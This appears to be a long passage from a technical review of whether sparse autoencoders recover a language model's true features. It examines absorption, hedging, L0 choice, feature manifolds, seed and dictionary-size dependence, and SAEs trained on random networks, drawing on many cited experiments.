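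In one case the team added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. This fits the hedging account well, but nobody can confirm that the "rel" latent became more accurate without knowing the true features. The measurement does directly show that a latent's direction depends on which other latents are in the dictionary.

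Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, and hedging gets worse as it shrinks. The experiments on Gemma-2-2B don't suggest that a size in between avoids both, since absorption already occurs at 16,000 latents and hedging persists at 65,536.

Chanin and colleagues propose balancing the two errors instead. Absorption subtracts the elephant direction from the animal latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so in the right proportion the two could cancel. They modified the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries together and requires each to reconstruct the activations on its own. Their version gives the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary.

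On Gemma-2-2B, with five nested dictionaries and 32,768 latents in total, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards gave the best results. This beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, including one that tests how well a few latents can detect known concepts. Higher weights did better on another benchmark, which should measure much the same thing as one of those that improved, and the team could not explain why. They also show that no single weight can always balance every pair of features, so the repair reduces the two errors but does not remove them.

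### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary of the right size can learn the wrong features if the analyst sets the wrong L0. The smallest experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* has five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One of the five tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8 (L0 is an average here, so it can be fractional), an SAE that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the one they tend to occur with.

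If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could therefore contain a small negative component for Harry Potter. Such mixtures could be common, since most topics rarely occur together.

A larger experiment used 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. The wrong dictionary learned at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Researchers often rank SAE designs by reconstruction error at equal L0, which here would place the wrong dictionary above the true features.

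Whether L0 rose or fell during training also mattered. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. Starting with a high L0 is therefore an easy precaution, provided the analyst knows which L0 to stop at.

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a way to estimate the right L0 without knowing the true features. Latents that mix the same features have overlapping decoder directions, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of these directions should be lowest at the right L0. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was also lowest near the true L0 when the 50 features shared only 40 dimensions and so could not all be perpendicular.

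For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, the SAEs also detected known concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

Several findings make it doubtful that a real model has one correct L0. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the cosine curve is nearly flat over a wide range, so it can be used to rule out values that are far too low but not to find the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling test, which used the same model but different SAEs, the best letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best L0 varied by letter.

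The right L0 also depends on the dictionary size. When the dictionary had only 25 latents for the 50 features, the cosine was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, which is the average number active among the 25 most common features.

### Features that are curved

In all these experiments, each feature was a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours lie along curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses positions along the curve, and that the curve isn't just a by-product of plotting the data.

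An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that act as coordinates. Alternatively, it can tile the manifold with many latents, each of which fires on one patch. A sparsity penalty favours tiling, as a circle of radius 1 illustrates. Suppose n decoder directions point to evenly spaced places on the circle, and an ideal encoder writes each point as a combination of the two nearest. The reconstruction is exact for any n of at least 4, and the average latent activity is

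$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

Suppose an SAE exactly reconstructs points on a unit circle, using evenly spaced latents with unit-length decoder directions and building each point from the two nearest latents. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations, then averages 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24, so it keeps falling as latents are added even though the circle has only two dimensions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle and found that dozens of latents could tile it before the loss levelled off.

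Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on sparse mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions, using 512 latents. A small group of latents captured each manifold best when about four latents were active on each input. The SAE broke manifolds into fragments when fewer were active. When many more were active, it used redundant latents that covered overlapping regions of different sizes, which the researchers call dilution.

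*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of this work, reports that SAEs trained on real networks show dilution. In one example, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels may be accurate where the latents fire, but if the model's variable is temperature, no single latent in the dictionary represents it.

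Tiling could also use up a dictionary. Imagine that the SAE has N latents to distribute among features, where the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving n latents to a feature reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. A small β means that extra latents on the same manifold keep bringing small gains. Michaud and colleagues show that if β is less than α, the number of features that receive any latents grows only as

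$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for instance, a dictionary 100 times as large would find only about 46 times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because the rest of its latents represented the manifold. This would be a problem for ELK, because a feature for an unusual kind of theft would be among the rare ones that the dictionary omits.

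Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this, since both α and β depend on features that researchers can't list. Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points on a toy manifold varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling it and the loss levelled off early. A likely explanation is that the region where a ReLU latent fires has a flat boundary. A boundary that cuts off a short arc of one circle cuts off a much wider arc of a larger circle, so a latent can't select a narrow range of angles at every distance. If features in real models vary in strength in this way, tiling may not waste many latents.

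If an SAE does spread a manifold over many latents, the analyst can try to reassemble it. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tended to fire together or to avoid firing together. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found both manifolds already known to the team and new ones. The researchers acknowledge that it is less reliable when one latent covers parts of several manifolds. Comparing groups instead of single latents could also show when two runs had split the same circle into different patches.

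### From synthetic data to real activations

We can learn more about real models from failures in synthetic experiments than from successes. If an SAE can't recover five perpendicular features because the analyst set L0 slightly too low, there is little reason to trust it with millions of overlapping features whose number nobody knows. But added realism can also reduce errors. Variation in strength stopped SAEs from tiling manifolds and made absorption partial instead of complete. The toy experiments therefore show which errors to look for in a language model, but not how large they will be.

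Absorption has the best support outside synthetic data, because the spelling test had both known correct answers and interventions on the model. But spelling may be an extreme case, because "short" always starts with S, and thousands of other words have equally fixed first letters. Concepts such as deception or tampering may be less strictly tied to their specific forms. That would make absorption weaker, though the toy results suggest it wouldn't disappear.

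A synthetic test also assumes that a list of true features exists, since it scores the dictionary against one. It can show whether an SAE recovers that list under particular conditions, but not whether a language model has such a list, because the experimenter put the list in the synthetic data.

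## Experiments that change the dictionary and keep the model

Researchers can test how much an SAE's latents depend on the analyst's choices without having a list of the language model's features. They keep the model fixed, train another SAE with one setting changed, and count how many of the original latents reappear. They have tested changes to the dictionary size, random seed, sparsity rule and training text, some better than others.

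Counting requires a rule for when two latents match, because every run lists its latents in an arbitrary order. Most studies compare decoder directions and accept a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, two random directions rarely have a cosine above 0.15, so almost no matches arise by chance. But the rule also matches directions as far as 46° apart, where each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

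### Feature splitting and stitching

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. One of their SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger SAE split this into three latents, for base64 letters, base64 digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues later found latents for particular chemical elements that had no equivalent in a smaller dictionary. Splitting suggests that the smaller dictionary represents the same things more coarsely, while the missing element latents suggest that it leaves some things out.

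Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to tell these cases apart. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so an analyst can add the contribution of one latent from a large SAE to a small SAE's output and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already represented that information and the sum now counts it twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

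Testing every combination would take too long, so they used similarity as a shortcut. A latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ counts as novel if

$$\max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{d}'_j) < \theta$$

where the $\mathbf{d}'_j$ are the small SAE's directions. They chose the threshold θ after looking at how well similarity predicted the change in error.

They applied this to eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents and the same training text and sparsity penalty. With θ at 0.7, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, or 43%, had no match in the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text that activated this latent, error was higher than on other text by 0.59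 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one.

The other 879 latents each resembled at least one latent in the smaller dictionary. When the researchers swapped such latents in for their counterparts from the smaller dictionary, the number of latents active on an input almost always fell. Some were narrow latents produced by splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Enlarging a dictionary can therefore combine units as well as split them.

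Two SAEs of the same size matched on 94% of their latents, so changing the size altered the dictionary far more than retraining did. Repeating the stitching on two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, again revealed both kinds of latent, but this time required a threshold of 0.4. All Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so any resemblance between them may partly reflect that shared starting point.

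Leask and colleagues conclude that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete and that no single size gives a complete list of atomic features. In their GPT-2 series, the last doubling, to 98,304 latents, still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14, so nothing suggests that this size was enough. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

The incompleteness of small dictionaries is a weak objection to the "true features" conjecture, though. If a model had 100,000 features and each larger SAE found more of them, stitching would also find novel latents at every step. The merged latents are harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because a dictionary approaching a fixed list of features shouldn't replace correct entries with combinations of them.

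### Taking latents apart

To test whether SAE features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an existing one. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a small set of "meta-latents". For a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 directions, they used 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A rugby latent decomposed into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that begin with R. The team then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

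The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with that of its nearest ordinary latent reduced the meta-SAE's accuracy only slightly. Latents in a large dictionary seem to be systematically related to those in a small one.

The model could still have a variable for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and most of Einstein's meta-latents would apply equally well to Max Planck. A model that produces different facts about the two men must store something that distinguishes them, and this could be in the 45% that the meta-SAE missed. The Einstein direction might also be close to the scientist direction only because the two occur in similar text, not because the model builds one from the other. And the meta-SAE's decomposition depends on the dictionary size and sparsity the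 analyst chose for it, just as the original SAE's features do.

Neither ELK nor natural abstraction requires atomic features, so an Einstein latent that splits into parts could still be usable for both if other analysts would also find it.

### Several latents for one direction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, say that someone explaining a model's output needs "atomic interpretable units", and they derive five criteria for a dictionary that supplies them. Latents should not duplicate one another, each should stand for one concept, and together they should cover the concepts of interest. Every latent should be active on some inputs, and few should be active on any one input.

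Existing scores usually give every latent equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Zhang and Wang therefore measure a latent's dominance, its average share of the total latent activity. The SAEs had dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, and in the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activity.

The test of whether a latent stands for one concept used two language models. The first wrote an explanation of the latent from examples. The second used that explanation to rank three new passages by how strongly they activated the latent. Random guessing would produce the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the second model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was absent in two of the seven SAE designs, but it persisted in comparisons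 of latents that fired equally often. If dominant latents were the closest to a model's own variables, one would expect the rankings to be more accurate for them.

Latents in the dominant quarter also had about 1.6 times the average number of near-duplicates, meaning other latents whose decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7 with theirs. For example, one SAE trained on Pythia-160M has a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but on a sample of text where they fired 316 and 57 times, they fired together only seven times. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by similar amounts.

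They call this pattern feature sharding. The model may have a single variable here that the SAE divides by context, or it may have two variables with overlapping effects. In either case, a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain proportionally more directions. Sharding also exposes a weakness in the usual matching rule, which would count the "the" latent in one dictionary and the "whose" latent in another as the same.

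Zhang and Wang define "one concept" relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail, so their criteria depend partly on the reader. They also say that meeting all five criteria is not enough to show that the model's later layers use a latent, so a dictionary could score well on their tests and still describe the model in terms of concepts the model doesn't use.

### The random seed

The random seed is the cleanest setting to vary because its choice is arbitrary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They then paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if the two pairings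 agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. After seven more runs on Pythia, which brought the total to nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So the 42% averages together latents that recur in most runs and latents that appear in only one.

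The latents that recurred were easier to explain on average, but some found in only one run also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the other run responded to scattered characters inside words, often in languages other than English. An analyst with only the second SAE would have had no evidence of the first latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

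*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures the two groups more precisely. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, and recorded how often each latent from one run reappeared in the other 95. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In one analysis, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In another, which seems to use the same setting, the figures were 45% and 8%. The average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs.

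The unstable latents mattered much less to the model's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, the team switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more. In labels written by a language model, "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "wr", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

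This makes seed dependence less damaging for a general account of what a model does. It is less reassuring for ELK, because an average over ordinary text would barely change if the dictionary lost a latent that represents an undetectable theft.

The unstable share fell as the team increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but levelled off at about 8%. Dictionary size has a less consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents. In the later study, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at the same layer of Pythia-160M.

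### The sparsity rule

The low figures come mainly from TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which probably explains why 94% of their latents matched between SAEs of the same size. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports this with a comparison on GPT-2. All the SAEs in the table had 16,384 latents.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
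|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most reproducible but has the worst reconstruction. In TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction and makes the dictionary less reproducible. A likely reason is that a tighter limit leaves the SAE fewer equally good ways to describe an activation.

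This conflicts with the work on wrong L0 values. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that a low L0 mixes correlated features together in models other than GPT-2. If the same happens in GPT-2, an analyst who lowers L0 to get a more reproducible dictionary may be getting the same wrong latents every time. The L1 penalty also encourages merged latents, so the 81% in the first row is not evidence that those latents are correct.

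Lowering L0 also changes how activity is distributed across latents. Zhang and Wang grouped GPT-2 SAEs by design and size. In 17 of the 18 groups, SAEs with a lower L0 had a larger share of their activity in a few dominant latents. They ask whether stricter sparsity separates concepts or mostly suppresses the weaker latents.

None of these comparisons matches the latents of an SAE with an L0 of 32 to those of one with an L0 of 80. They show how reproducible the latents are at each setting, but not whether two settings give the same latents. The most direct evidence that changing the sparsity changes the latents themselves still comes from synthetic data.

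### The training text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training text in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and used the same test as Paulo and Belrose to match the latents with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of matched latents for Gemma-2-2B.

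| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The reconstructions converged much sooner. With 25 or 50 million tokens, they were nearly as good as the reference, even though most of the latents were different. Scores for how well a language model could explain the latents did not consistently improve with more data. Standard benchmarks would therefore give an analyst little reason to prefer one of these SAEs to another, although the choice would change the resulting list of concepts.

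The true agreement may be even lower. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them both latents have the same index in their dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same initial weights, in which case the shared initialization may have produced some of the matches.

They also varied which activations the SAE was trained on. One method sampled activations at random, and the other repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those already chosen. The second method favoured unusual activations, and at 5 million tokens it raised the average length of the selected activations by 29%. Training on these samples gave worse reconstructions, but the latents were easier to explain in 79% of comparisons. Choosing training data to make latents easier to explain could therefore give an analyst clearer concepts but a less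 accurate picture of the model's ordinary activity.

Changing the kind of text an SAE is trained on has a more obvious effect. For example, SAEs learned the refusal latent well only from chat-formatted text. Dictionaries trained without such text are less complete, and the analyst can reduce this problem by adding it. The model could refuse whichever text the SAE was trained on, so the result doesn't imply that the text created the latent.

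Peng and colleagues measured the overlap more generally by training SAEs on five collections of text. They used embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search. The SAEs for any two collections shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For comparison, they also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched between any two collections. SAE latents therefore depend on the text much less than principal components do, though in every pair at least two fifths of them had no match.

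SAEs can also be trained on text that the model itself generated. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues in which SAEs trained this way were more stable across seeds. Outside text may contain material that is foreign to the model, so some seed dependence may come from a poor fit between the text and the model.

### One structure at several resolutions

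A defender of SAEs can accept that dictionaries change with size and reply that they are like maps at different scales. A map of Europe and a map of Paris share few labels but describe the same territory. On this view, feature splitting should be expected if concepts form a hierarchy, where "animal" contains "elephant", and it is a mistake to require one flat list to contain every level at the best possible sparsity.

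Matryoshka SAEs, with their nested dictionaries, put this idea into the training. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the loss adds up the errors at every chosen size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m_j}\|_2^2$$

Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, used nested dictionaries of 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384 latents.

The extra terms discourage absorption. In the earlier example, 5% of inputs are elephants, and an elephant's activation is the sum of perpendicular "animal" and "elephant" directions, each of length 1. If the inner dictionary has only an animal latent and that latent is off for elephants, the inner reconstruction misses both directions, and the average squared error over all inputs is 0.10. If the latent stays on, only the elephant direction is missing and the error is 0.05. An ordinary SAE has no inner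 dictionary, so switching the animal latent off adds no such error.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs on synthetic parent and child features, where the ordinary SAE showed absorption and the Matryoshka SAE avoided it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had much less absorption, splitting and merging than other designs on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. The Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed activations competitively, and their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

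The same paper notes that hedging remains a problem with nested training, because the inner dictionaries are small. Zhang and Wang found another problem with Matryoshka SAEs, which most other designs share. The dominant latents were harder to explain than the rest, by four percentage points.

These results show that an analyst can build one dictionary with several levels without giving up much. They are weaker evidence that the model itself has those levels. The analyst chooses where one level ends and the next begins, and the small dictionary's latents appear in the large one because the training procedure places them there. Nesting also does not require a hierarchy of concepts. Principal components can be computed for any data, and they are ordered so that the first k give a good reconstruction for every k.

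A fairer test of the map analogy is to train dictionaries of each size separately and check whether they agree, since nothing in the training requires them to. Peng and colleagues did this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found that 43% of the latents in a larger dictionary were novel, meaning that a smaller one lacked them. The two results are compatible because a larger dictionary can contain most of a smaller one's latents and still add many new ones.

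Peng and colleagues also followed three hierarchies, of word beginnings, places and species. They predicted that a general latent lost through splitting would return once the dictionary was large enough to hold both it and the more specific latents. In some cases, as predicted, SAEs recovered the general concept less well as the dictionary grew, then better again, and recovery at every level was best at about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

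This is the best evidence so far against the claim that dictionary size determines the latents. But the 70% of 4,000 latents that persisted make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, and the experiment can't show whether the other 98% would persist in a larger one. The latents that persisted also probably represent the most common patterns in the training text, and SAE training rewards representing a common pattern whether or not the model uses it as a variable. The result also comes from embedding models, whereas Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. Nobody has shown whether the difference comes from the models, the choice of L0 or the measure of recovery.

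### Surviving latents and surviving subspaces

A substantial share of single latents survive a change in the dictionary's seed or size, and a smaller share survive a change in its training text. None of these experiments changed all three at once, so nobody knows how many latents would survive that.

An analyst can at least select the latents that recur across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. On benchmarks, it was slightly better at detecting known concepts with a single latent and slightly worse at removing one concept without disturbing others. During the further training, however, some latents drifted back to less reproducible directions. The unstable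 directions are therefore useful for reconstruction, and standard training tends to bring them back.

The researchers tested whether the unstable latents from different runs share a subspace, like the plane that contains the circle of weekdays. They found the subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents, and it fitted another run's almost as well. This held for subspaces of many different sizes. A simple classifier trained to pick out one run's unstable latents from their directions alone also worked about as well on another run as on its own.

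They reproduced the effect with synthetic data. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, confined 20 of them to a single plane, and trained SAEs from several seeds. The other 80 features reappeared almost perfectly. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the right region. All 20 were definite directions in the data, so a latent can fail to reappear even when there is a definite feature to find.

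In GPT-2, though, the shared region is very large. By the team's measure, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones over about 620. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of a typical direction. Some agreement between runs is also inevitable, since every SAE reconstructs the same activations, which vary more in some directions than in others. A recurring region of several hundred dimensions therefore mainly shows where the SAE performs poorly, and an analyst couldn't read a fact about a diamond from it. A much smaller recurring structure, such as a plane for the days of the week, would be a credible part of a model's ontology. Methods that divide the region into small groups, such as the clustering by Bhalla and colleagues, would support a stronger claim only if they returned the same groups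 from every seed.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) found in *PHYSSAE* that hardly any latents recurred when they retrained an SAE on the same network. They studied networks that learn to solve physics equations, such as those for heat flow or wave motion, and trained three SAEs with 512 latents each on every network's 128-unit last hidden layer. After the best one-to-one matching, the average cosine between latents from different runs was only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of latents passed 0.7. For comparison, a random direction in 128 dimensions has a cosine of around 0.25 with the nearest of 512 other random directions.

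Patil and colleagues argue that the latents' causal role was still stable. They removed the latents that best tracked known physical quantities and measured where in space and time the network's output changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% for principal components. They report that this figure varied little between seeds, and infer that the localisation is a property of the network rather than of a particular SAE.

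Their experiment doesn't establish this. The seeds in that comparison were those of the physics network, and the procedure they describe measures localisation with only one of the three SAEs for each network. The small variation they report is also hard to find in their results table, where the spread across quantities and seeds is between 0.11 and 0.33. And the localisation has a simpler explanation. The network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so removing latent k, with value $z_k$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_k$, changes the output at each point by

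$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{out}\,\mathbf{d}_k)$$

The second factor is the same everywhere, so the effect is largest wherever the latent is most active. Any latent active in only a small part of the domain will have a localised effect, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the network. A sparse dictionary with a purely linear encoder localised its effects almost as well, at 34%. To separate the network's contribution from the SAE's, the researchers would need to take the latents that track one quantity, such as the wave's position, from all three SAEs and check whether removing each has the same effect on the network's answer.

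## Experiments that change the model and keep the method

The same latents could appear with every seed and dictionary size and still describe something other than the model. Text itself has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and a network's activations may carry that structure even if the network has learned nothing. Researchers can test for this by training the same kind of SAE on different networks. If the latents describe what a model has learned, an untrained network should give worse ones. Two trained models that have learned the same variables should have matching dictionaries.

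### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same models with random weights. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third was the model before its first training step. They also ran a control that ought to fail, in which they used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

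To score a latent, a language model wrote an explanation of it from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in new examples were the ones that activated the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the control on explained variance and on the cosine between activations and their reconstructions. Another standard metric, how much a network's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation, doesn't apply here because an untrained network predicts badly either way.

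An untrained network can yield explainable latents because it passes its input on. Suppose the input vector is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of variables and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The sparse variables are the same, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that recovered $\mathbf{z}$ would have found structure in the data that the network did not create. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network with a nonlinear step made its inputs look sparser than they were, so some of the structure may come from the architecture. They leave open whether the data or the architecture matters more.

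The simplest sparse variable in text is the identity of the current token. To see to what extent the latents were just detecting tokens, the team measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth, which suggests that many of their latents respond to only one or a few tokens.

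Dictionary size may explain part of the tie. The SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary could give each token its own latent. Consistent with this, the random networks scored relatively poorly at the smallest size and closed the gap at the largest.

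However, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the chess result reflects the data. A rare word appears sparsely in the text itself and already has a meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

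The tie is mainly evidence that the metric is weak. An explanation score measures how well a description predicts when a latent fires. A detector for the token "whale" will score well in any network that keeps its tokens distinct, because its description is perfectly accurate. The entropy results show that the trained models' latents were different in kind, but the scores did not reflect this. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title places the fault with the metrics instead of the SAEs, which seems right. But the result still weakens one of the original reasons for believing in SAEs, which is that so many of their latents have clear labels.

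### Randomising part of the sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They began with synthetic data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

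This test is very crowded, because K log(N/K), the quantity in Klindt and colleagues' recovery condition, is about 101 and the space has only 100 dimensions. Language models probably have more room, so the low recovery rates may not carry over. But TopK's success shows that the task was possible, and the other designs' failure shows that explained variance is a poor measure of whether the directions are right.

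For real activations, the team compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at random values, and the encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

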